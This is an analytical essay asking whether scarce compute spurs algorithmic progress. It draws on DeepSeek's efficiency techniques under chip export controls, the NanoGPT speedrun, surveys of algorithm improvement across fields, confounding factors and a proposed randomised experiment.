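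Latent attention saves memory, mainly when people use the model. A transformer refers back to earlier tokens through many parallel units called attention heads. To avoid repeating calculations, the program stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each head and each earlier token. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each list, that is 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

Latent attention stores one compressed list for all the heads, and the network reconstructs their keys and values from it. If the list has 512 numbers and another 64 record the token's position, the program stores 57 times fewer numbers. Multi-query attention and a related method had already reduced memory use by having heads share keys and values, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that these methods made models less accurate.

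8-bit numbers take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers, and suitable chips can process them about twice as fast. DeepSeek still used more precise formats for some steps. Training with 8-bit numbers is cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't count toward the algorithmic share.

DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data. This was particularly useful because different experts sit on different chips, and tokens have to travel between them over the H800's slow links.

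### What the 2.788 million hours leave out

DeepSeek's figure covers only the official training run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also describes using a separate reasoning model, R1, to improve V3's reasoning, but lists no chip-hours for training R1.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* allows a rough estimate of part of the missing research compute. Barnett lists five innovations in V3 that DeepSeek developed itself, and the published experiments behind them used about 5.4 × 10^23 operations. V3's pretraining used 3.3 × 10^24, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The published experiments therefore add about a sixth to the pretraining compute. The true figure must be higher, because it would include failed experiments and others that DeepSeek never published.

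The cost of one training run is also a poor guide to a company's resources. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not very different from that of American AI labs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

### Did export controls lead to these methods?

The case that scarce compute leads developers to better algorithms is strongest for the DeepSeek methods that match the limits of its chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's own account, says that its engineers fitted each design decision to the hardware's constraints. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

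If Liang was right, Salter's objection is weaker here, because DeepSeek had money but could not buy the chips it wanted. The timing also fits, since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 and DeepSeek published its sparse expert design and latent attention in 2024.

One reply is that V3 was no more efficient than the trend would predict. *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* (DatacenterDynamics, January 2025) reported Amodei's estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. By then, he expected a model as good as the leading American ones to cost three to four times less than they had, and he thought V3 was about a factor of two behind them. On these figures, a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

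*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defends export controls, and Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek. His argument also relies on the training costs of closed models, which outsiders cannot check. V3 looks much better when compared with Llama 3.1, which came out only five months earlier. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of just 1.8 in that time, not 11. But Meta had chosen not to use sparse expert layers, so Llama was not the most efficient model that developers knew how to build.

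V3 also relied heavily on other people's work. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek, and the true share from outside is probably higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. In 2023, American researchers published a method for training language models with 8-bit numbers, and researchers at Meta had already proposed training a model to predict several tokens at once. Sparse expert layers date back to at least 2017. DeepSeek improved these methods, and claims in its report to be the first to demonstrate 8-bit training on an extremely large model.

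Liang's complaint about chips only partly supports the idea that scarce compute leads developers to find better algorithms. It shows that DeepSeek had a reason to save compute, but also that its savings had not made up for the chips it lacked. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change predicts this, since better technology usually replaces only part of a lost input.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

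DeepSeek's compute has been limited and has grown slowly. The pretraining compute estimates in the table use the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out some of attention's computation and all training after pretraining.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
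| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Compute grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. At the long-run rate for the largest training runs, 4.2-fold a year, it would have grown almost sevenfold.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes further savings, mostly for long texts. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory for keys and values. A new way of dividing up the experts' work lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, which sped up general use of the model by 50 to 73%. DeepSeek tested this method on Nvidia and Huawei chips. It calculated that V4-Pro needs only one gigabyte per second of communication for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, so slower links between chips matter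 less.

Despite these savings, DeepSeek trails the best models. Its own report puts V4-Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says the gap feels larger. Chinese journalists, translated by ChinaTalk, reported that DeepSeek postponed image-generation training for V4 because it lacked compute and cash.

The same reports attribute part of V4's delay to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. This resembles the cotton shortage, when British inventors put their effort into using Indian cotton. DeepSeek's engineers had a substitute for Nvidia chips, and adapting to it took time they could have spent on more efficient algorithms. ChinaTalk thinks V4 probably still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

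V4.1-Flash is better evidence of continued algorithmic progress. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, before later training, the model was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the estimates in the table, V4.1-Flash used 2.2 times less pretraining compute than V4-Pro. Amodei's trend would predict a factor of about 1.7 over the four and a half months between the releases. DeepSeek did slightly better than that, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence, and DeepSeek credits some of the improvement to better data.

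The largest savings are again in memory. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes of keys and values per token, a quarter as much as V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model. DeepSeek says it sought these savings because AI agents, which read a great deal of text during long tasks, have made memory and data transfer expensive. Scarce chips would make the savings more valuable, but so would the rapid growth of the market for agents.

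DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash matches the leading closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, on most benchmarks. It admits that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, and the largest closed systems in work with images. *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势* (2026), an October analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, is more cautious. It presents an updated version as a competitor to the smaller closed models, and notes that the update cut the cost of an agent's task from 3.3 to 1.3 yuan. DeepSeek thus seems to have made more progress on cost than on the most demanding tasks.

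Chips are still scarce. *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (The Standard, 2026) reports that DeepSeek expected it could cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei could deliver new systems in volume. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them, and in June *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

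DeepSeek is only one company, and nobody knows what it would have achieved with unlimited chips. It has also lost several leading researchers to other companies, so a lack of compute was not the only cause of its delays.

### How much compute do new algorithms take to develop?

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table lists some of them, with his estimates of how many operations each original paper's experiments used and, where possible, the combined speed of the chips. One H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

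| Innovation | Year | Operations | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| DeepSeek's sparse expert layers | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | unknown |
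| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | unknown |

Developers could have produced about half of the 36 innovations with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half with a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

A developer short of compute would probably face both limits at once. By Barnett's figures, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 operations, which is slightly below GPT-2's training compute. Six of those 18 needed much more than eight H100s because they spread work over many chips. That leaves 12 innovations, a third of the total. None of DeepSeek's five is among them, since even the one that took the least compute used 2.8 × 10^21 operations. DeepSeek was short of chips only in comparison with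 its largest competitors.

The count treats every innovation as equally valuable. The transformer probably saved more compute than any other innovation on the list, and its inventors needed only eight chips of a 2016 design. However, a small experiment can be enough to invent a method without showing how well it works in a large model. Barnett counts only the first paper on each innovation, so the count leaves out later tests at larger scale and failed experiments.

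Because of these omissions, the caps might have blocked more innovations than he estimates. But researchers under a cap could have used smaller experiments or abandoned unpromising ones sooner. Barnett's data cannot show whether a cap would also encourage methods that work well with less compute, because they come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of it.

Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations to develop, the compute needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If this continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 operations, nearly a third of what V3's pretraining used. The trend may partly reflect the growing supply of compute, since researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether they need to or not.

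### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

The effect of a shortage of research compute depends on whether more or better researchers can substitute for the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their elasticity applies to producing algorithms, while the one in Acemoglu's model applies to producing finished goods.

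They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute, K, and researchers, H. With w for the wage and r for the price of compute, this gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Their estimate of the elasticity, σ, is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate falls to -0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

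The same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and both research compute per researcher and the size of the largest training runs grow 100-fold. The first version gives a σ of ln(100)/ln(10), or 2, because companies responded strongly to the lower price of compute. In the second version, an experiment the size of the largest training run costs ten times as much as before, yet the number of these experiments per researcher is unchanged. Companies did not replace experiments with researchers when experiments became more expensive, so σ is zero.

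The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate is not robust either. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and that value would make compute and researchers mild complements.

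The answer may depend on the kind of algorithm. If an improvement saves the same amount at every scale, researchers can test it in a small model and use clever experiments in place of large ones. If the gain changes with scale, as with the transformer and many optimisers, small tests are less informative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treats a shortage of experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves the question to future research.

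### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants start from a network with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Using eight H100s, they must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. Because everyone uses the same hardware, all the improvement comes from algorithms and software.

The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold improvement across 77 records. In June, Wang (2026) reported on X a further drop from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which would make the total improvement about 35-fold.

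Contest entrants made training 31 times faster in under two years, which is much faster progress than most estimates for language models. But many of the early entries added methods that larger developers already used. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that entrants adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas that began in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. The last group accounts for only about 14% of the improvement on a log scale.

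Two analyses of the gains since GPT-2 was first trained in 2019, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, found that the operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Progress at this small scale has been slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models in general, a doubling time of 8.4 months, which implies a factor of about 2.7 a year. That would make sense if many algorithms save more in larger models, though their estimate uses a different method from the two analyses.

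Entrants changed almost every part of the training process. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes from a period in 2025 and roughly estimates how many seconds each one saved. Changes to the network and its training saved about 19 seconds, and better engineering saved about nine. The largest savings, about four seconds each, came from varying how much preceding text the network can use during training and from using different batch sizes for different parameters. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that, over the whole contest, the fall in training time closely follows the estimated fall in operations.

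The contest limits compute for the final run, but not for the research. For a related contest that counts training steps instead of time, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes letting two AI agents search for improvements for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, and reduced the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930. The search used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one small run to cut the number of steps by 2%. As in the SAT Competition, a strict limit on each run encouraged people to improve algorithms, and they had plenty of compute to search for improvements.

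### From a small contest to very large models

The contest's most influential product is Muon, an optimiser that appeared in the third record. AdamW adjusts each parameter largely on its own, whereas Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a table and adjusts them together. The proposed change to the table usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon gives them all about the same strength.

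Finding the directions exactly would take too much work, so Muon repeatedly multiplies tables together in a way that changes every direction's strength, s, to

a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵

DeepSeek-V4's version begins with eight rounds in which a, b and c are 3.4445, -4.7750 and 2.0315. A weak direction with a strength of 0.01 grows to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09 in the first four rounds, then fluctuates around 1. Two more rounds with values of 2, -1.5 and 0.5 bring it closer to 1. For example, a strength of 0.70 becomes 0.97 and then 1.00.

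Developers have since used Muon to train some of the largest open models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the network in the contest. Its developers used Muon for most of the model and kept AdamW for a few parts.

The adoption of Muon shows that a method developed on a very small budget can work in a very large model, but it doesn't show how much compute the method saves there. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of the best alternatives to AdamW shrank as models grew. DeepSeek chose Muon because it sped up learning and made training more stable, and stability alone may justify using it in a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

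Ideas have also moved in the other direction. One later record used a table of word pairs partly based on Engram, a memory component DeepSeek developed and later included in V4.1-Flash. Many other records came from adjusting settings for this particular task, and those adjustments are much less likely to help anyone train a larger model.

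## Does the pattern hold across many domains, and what else could explain it?

Two surveys cover many kinds of computing. Neither shows that algorithms did more where compute budgets were small, and neither recorded budgets well enough to test the idea properly. Several other factors could produce the pattern that the scarcity hypothesis predicts, or hide it.

### Six domains in 2013

Grace looked at SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She mostly gathered existing records, such as competition results and rating lists. The table shows her main findings. A stone is one step of handicap in Go.

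| Domain | Compute used | Yearly progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | One machine, up to a few hours | 5–15% faster | Nearly all, since the machines barely changed |
| Mixed-integer programming | One machine | Twice as fast | All, since the machine was the same |
| Chess | Mostly home computers | 50 rating points | About half |
| Go | Anything from one computer to a cluster | One stone | About half |
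| Factoring | 10,000 times more after two decades | 5.5 more digits | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Supercomputers | Not given as a rate | About half |
| Machine learning | Varied | Shrinking gains in accuracy | Not separated |

Grace estimates that, overall, algorithmic gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, which makes the algorithmic share of progress 33 to 50%. That range doesn't cover every domain, since factoring and machine learning have no estimate and mixed-integer programming algorithms improved faster than hardware. It's unclear whether SAT fits the range. A gain of 5–15% a year is less than half the pace of hardware that doubles in speed every two years, but Grace's more detailed results show solving times falling by 12–29% a year, which would be 37–99% of that pace.

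The machine-learning results are also out of date. AI Impacts points out that nobody has updated the findings since 2013 and that machine learning has progressed faster since then.

These domains can be ordered only roughly by compute budget. SAT and mixed-integer programming belong near the bottom, physics simulation near the top, and chess somewhere in between. Algorithms contributed about half of the progress in both chess and physics, so their share shows no trend with compute budget.

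Even this rough order is uncertain because the records often omit the hardware. Go programs on the main public server could run on any machine, and their owners tended to use better machines for important contests. The 2008 jump in Swedish chess ratings reflects both a much stronger program and the new hardware.

How scarce compute was in a field also depends on whether we count only the final training run or all the research behind it. In an email that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that AlexNet's developers could train a network in about a week on one machine, and that they spent eight months trying ways to improve it. If the machine was busy throughout, their research used about 35 times as much compute as one training run. Image recognition research in 2012 therefore had much more compute than the final run suggests.

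### 113 families of algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) conducted a much broader study, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families. Each family is a group of algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it needed fewer operations in the worst case as the problem grew.

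One family finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The obvious method, from 1977, takes about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. By 1982, researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally n. The algorithmic gain from the first method to the last is

n³ / n = n²

or a million-fold for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion-fold for a list of a million. To turn a gain G over t years into a yearly rate, Sherry and Thompson calculated G^(1/t) - 1. Spread over 40 years, the same discoveries would count as 41% a year for the short list and 100% a year for the long one.

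They measured hardware progress by the growth in chip speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017. The table gives the results for the 110 families they could compare.

| Problem size, n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the median family, algorithmic progress outpaces hardware progress only at a problem size of about a trillion. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of these already had the best possible algorithm, some had received little attention, and others were still too hard to solve at these sizes. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because researchers replaced exponential-time algorithms with ones whose work grew much more slowly with problem size.

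The operation counts ignore constant factors, which could make a complicated new algorithm look better than it is. For 65% of the families, Sherry and Thompson worked out the number of steps in the first and last algorithms, and found that including the constants made almost no difference. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception. The constants in the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm and its successors are enormous, and Sherry and Thompson know of no working program that uses these algorithms.

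Their rules also leave out most of the fields in which people have debated the role of compute. They excluded approximate methods, which rules out neural networks, and gave no credit for using less memory or making better use of parallel machines. They also counted a change from one exponential method to another as zero, so a SAT solver whose worst case remains exponential gets no credit for any speedup on practical problems.

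The timing offers some support for the scarcity hypothesis. In the 1970s, when computers were slow, researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the known ones. Both rates fell in later decades as compute became plentiful. But Sherry and Thompson offer other possible reasons for the decline. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, the easy discoveries may have run out, and many researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

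### Larger problems bring larger gains

The algorithmic share of progress can depend on problem size, which counts against explaining it by scarce compute alone. In nearest-neighbour search, a program looks for the stored item most similar to a given one. Sherry and Thompson found that better algorithms made this search about 15 times faster for 100 items and 4 million times faster for 100 million. These figures match a change from checking all n items to taking about log₂(n) steps. If hardware had also improved 1,000-fold, the algorithmic share would be 28% for the small collection and 69% for the large one.

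As with SAT solvers and multigrid, the same discovery therefore helps most where people have enough compute to attempt large problems, which is the opposite of what we would expect if algorithms accounted for more of the progress where compute was scarce.

Someone with a small budget may still have a large problem, however, because an ordinary computer can check 100 million short records in seconds. Even then, the additional gain on large problems comes from the arithmetic of the algorithm and would exist even if nobody had tried harder.

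Grace found a similar effect in actual running times. She compared the best times on the same SAT problems in competitions two years apart, between 2007 and 2011. Problems that first took under a second became 9% quicker to solve each year, those that took 1 to 100 seconds became 14% quicker, and longer ones became 24% quicker. Chance probably explains part of this. A problem that took unusually long in one competition, because no solver happened to suit it, would probably take less time in the next even without better algorithms.

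### When better algorithms change the budget

The scarcity hypothesis says that budgets affect algorithms, but algorithms also affect budgets. They can do so in two opposite ways.

A field may use little compute because its algorithms are good. Once a solver can find the best delivery schedule in a minute on a laptop, its owner has no reason to rent a cluster. An economist comparing this field with others might mistakenly conclude that scarce compute had led to the good algorithms.

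Alternatively, a better algorithm can make a larger compute budget worth paying for. Few people would have paid for a huge training run using the methods of 1989, but AlexNet's success persuaded companies to invest. LeCun wrote that Google was so stunned by the result that it bought the company AlexNet's developers had formed. When better algorithms attract money in this way, good algorithms and large budgets appear together, even if small budgets do make researchers more inventive.

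A made-up example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Field A's algorithms improve 10-fold and field B's improve 100-fold, for reasons unrelated to compute. In the first two rows, the amount of work people want done grows 1,000-fold however much compute it takes, so more efficient algorithms reduce the compute they use. In the last two rows, better algorithms attract so much new work that compute grows by 1,000 times the algorithmic gain.

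| Response to better algorithms | Field | Algorithmic gain | Compute growth | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use less compute | A | 10 | 100 | 33% |
| People use less compute | B | 100 | 10 | 67% |
| People buy more compute | A | 10 | 10,000 | 20% |
| People buy more compute | B | 100 | 100,000 | 29% |

Even if compute has no effect on algorithms, the two can be correlated across fields, because better algorithms can change how much compute people use. If people respond by using less, the field with the larger algorithmic gain will have slower compute growth, which could be mistaken for evidence of inducement. If they respond by buying more, that field will have faster compute growth, which could be mistaken for evidence that abundant compute produces better algorithms.

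Real fields probably mix the two cases. Solvers are closer to the first case, since many users want an answer to one practical problem. Language models are closer to the second, because developers have used each gain in efficiency to train more capable models. A comparison between solvers and language models could therefore show slow compute growth alongside a large algorithmic share even if scarcity had no effect on algorithmic progress.

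### Which fields get studied

Researchers tend to study algorithms that have improved. Sherry and Thompson point out that a well-known claim by American presidential advisers, that algorithms had outpaced hardware "in many areas", relied on data from linear solvers alone. Grace warns that the best-known problems may be those with unusually fast progress. She recommends giving more weight to competitions than to histories written afterwards, and treating many of the estimates as optimistic.

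Her SAT data show how much this can matter. João Marques-Silva, one of the inventors of GRASP, collected solving times to illustrate the field's rapid progress. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speed-up of more than fivefold a year, though some of it may have come from faster machines. The competitions of 2007 to 2011 showed gains of perhaps 5–40% a year. Part of the gap may be due to the different periods, since clause learning arrived during the earlier one, but the choice of problems must also explain part of it. None of the solvers he listed, up to 2008, could solve another problem in the same collection.

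Physics has a similar example. According to a U.S. Department of Energy report that Grace quotes, computers made certain simulations of magnetic materials a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, while algorithms made them another ten million times faster. That gives algorithms a 70% share, but the report was written to win funding for large-scale simulation, so it is likely to feature striking examples.

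Selection can also create a false link between slow compute growth and large algorithmic gains. Suppose the two are unrelated, and each is either 10-fold or 1,000-fold. Researchers write only about fields whose total progress, the product of the two, is at least 10,000-fold. Every field they cover with 10-fold compute growth will then have a 1,000-fold algorithmic gain, while those with 1,000-fold compute growth may have either gain.

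| Algorithmic gain | Compute growth | Total progress | Does anyone study it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | Yes |

Every studied field with slow compute growth made a large algorithmic gain, but only half of those with fast growth did. Selection bias could explain this difference, because a field with neither good algorithms nor much compute would have made too little progress to attract attention. Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by taking their algorithm families from textbooks, although textbook authors may also prefer problems with interesting algorithms.

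### Different denominators and other differences between fields

Studies of solvers usually compare gains from algorithms with gains from faster hardware, while studies of neural networks often compare them with gains from all growth in compute, including growth from higher spending. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that AI training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to spending because hardware improved more slowly.

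The choice of denominator thus tends to follow the size of the budget, which alone can produce the predicted pattern. Ho and colleagues estimated that the algorithms behind language models become 2.7 times more efficient each year. Measured against compute, which grows fourfold a year, that gives algorithms 42% of the progress. Measured against chip performance per dollar, which has grown about 1.3-fold a year, their share would be 79%. Koch and colleagues' figures, which also use a hardware gain in the denominator, gave algorithms 57% of the progress in mixed-integer programming. So when both fields are measured against hardware gains, algorithms have the larger share in language models, where budgets are larger.

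Fields also differ in benchmark age, data supply and how well their programs suit parallel hardware, and each difference could distort a comparison. Developers often make the easiest gains when a benchmark is new, and may later tune their programs to its particular problems. More training examples can improve a program even if its algorithm stays the same. A field that cannot use many cores or graphics processors gets less usable compute from the same budget.

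The number of researchers may matter more than any of these. Grace found this hard to measure even for a one-person chess project, because nobody knew how much time the programmer spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other people.

### What a better test would need

A better test would start with a change in the supply of compute that was unrelated to how promising the field's algorithms were. Researchers would record budgets and research effort before and after the change, to separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of hiring more people. They would also measure algorithmic gains at several scales, since a team with little compute may find methods that help only in small runs.

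The slowdown in single-core speed during the 2000s is close to the right kind of change, because its causes lay in chip technology. If hardware drives algorithmic progress, as *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* proposes, sequential algorithms, which run one step at a time, should improve more slowly after the slowdown, while parallel ones should improve at the same pace as before. If scarce compute instead induces algorithmic progress, the sequential algorithms should improve faster.

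The results so far conflict. Progress in linear programming slowed, but Grace found that yearly reductions in SAT solving time rose from 13% in 2007–2009 to 36% in 2009–2011. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and the SAT competition changed its machines in 2011. Neither comparison accounts for research effort.

Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, come closer to isolating the effect of compute. They studied XSEDE, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, through which researchers applied for supercomputer time. The way XSEDE allocated this time let them separate the effect of limited compute on scientific production from other influences. But scientific production is an unreliable measure of algorithmic gains, because a group that received less time might publish fewer papers while writing more efficient programs, or publish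 just as many by moving to topics that needed less compute.

Export controls are another kind of supply change. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. After the rule, the affected firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, both relative to the comparison group.

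Those firms patented more in many areas, not just in technologies related to the restricted products. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to those products more than quadrupled, but the suppliers' other applications did not rise significantly.

The comparison has a weakness: officials considered whether China could buy a product elsewhere when deciding which restrictions to remove, so the products that stayed restricted may have been harder to replace from the start. Other economists have found the opposite effect for a different kind of sanction. Chinese firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents after the United States put them on a trade blacklist. None of this research measures how efficiently a program uses compute.

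*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) treats the unexpected success of graphics processors in training neural networks as a natural experiment. It examines which organisations took part in AI research afterwards, not how much their algorithms improved. Even if it had measured algorithmic improvement, the event would be a poor test of scarcity. A single contest result showed researchers both that graphics processors were useful and that deep networks were promising, so the change in compute was not independent of the algorithms' promise.

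### A possible experiment

An experiment could avoid these problems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomised compute budgets, tests at different scales and experiments that isolate the role of data. Textbook problems would be a poor choice because improvements are too rare. Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families had 163 improvements in about 80 years, or roughly two a year across all of them. By comparison, the NanoGPT speedrun had 77 records in less than two years.

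Organisers could recruit 80 teams of similar experience for a contest of that kind and assign them to conditions by lottery. Forty teams would develop a method for a final run of one minute and 40 for a run of 100 minutes on the same machine. Half of each set would get 100 chip-hours for research and the other half 10,000. The teams would log their working hours and keep their methods secret until the end, to prevent copying. The organisers would then train a model with every method at several compute budgets, including some larger than any team had used.

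If small final budgets encourage better algorithms, teams preparing for the one-minute run should make larger gains than teams with the same research compute preparing for the 100-minute run, when each method is tested at the budget it was designed for. If gains depend on scale, some methods designed for the 100-minute run should do badly in one minute but outperform the others in longer runs. If research compute is the main constraint, teams with 10,000 chip-hours should do better whichever final run they were preparing for.
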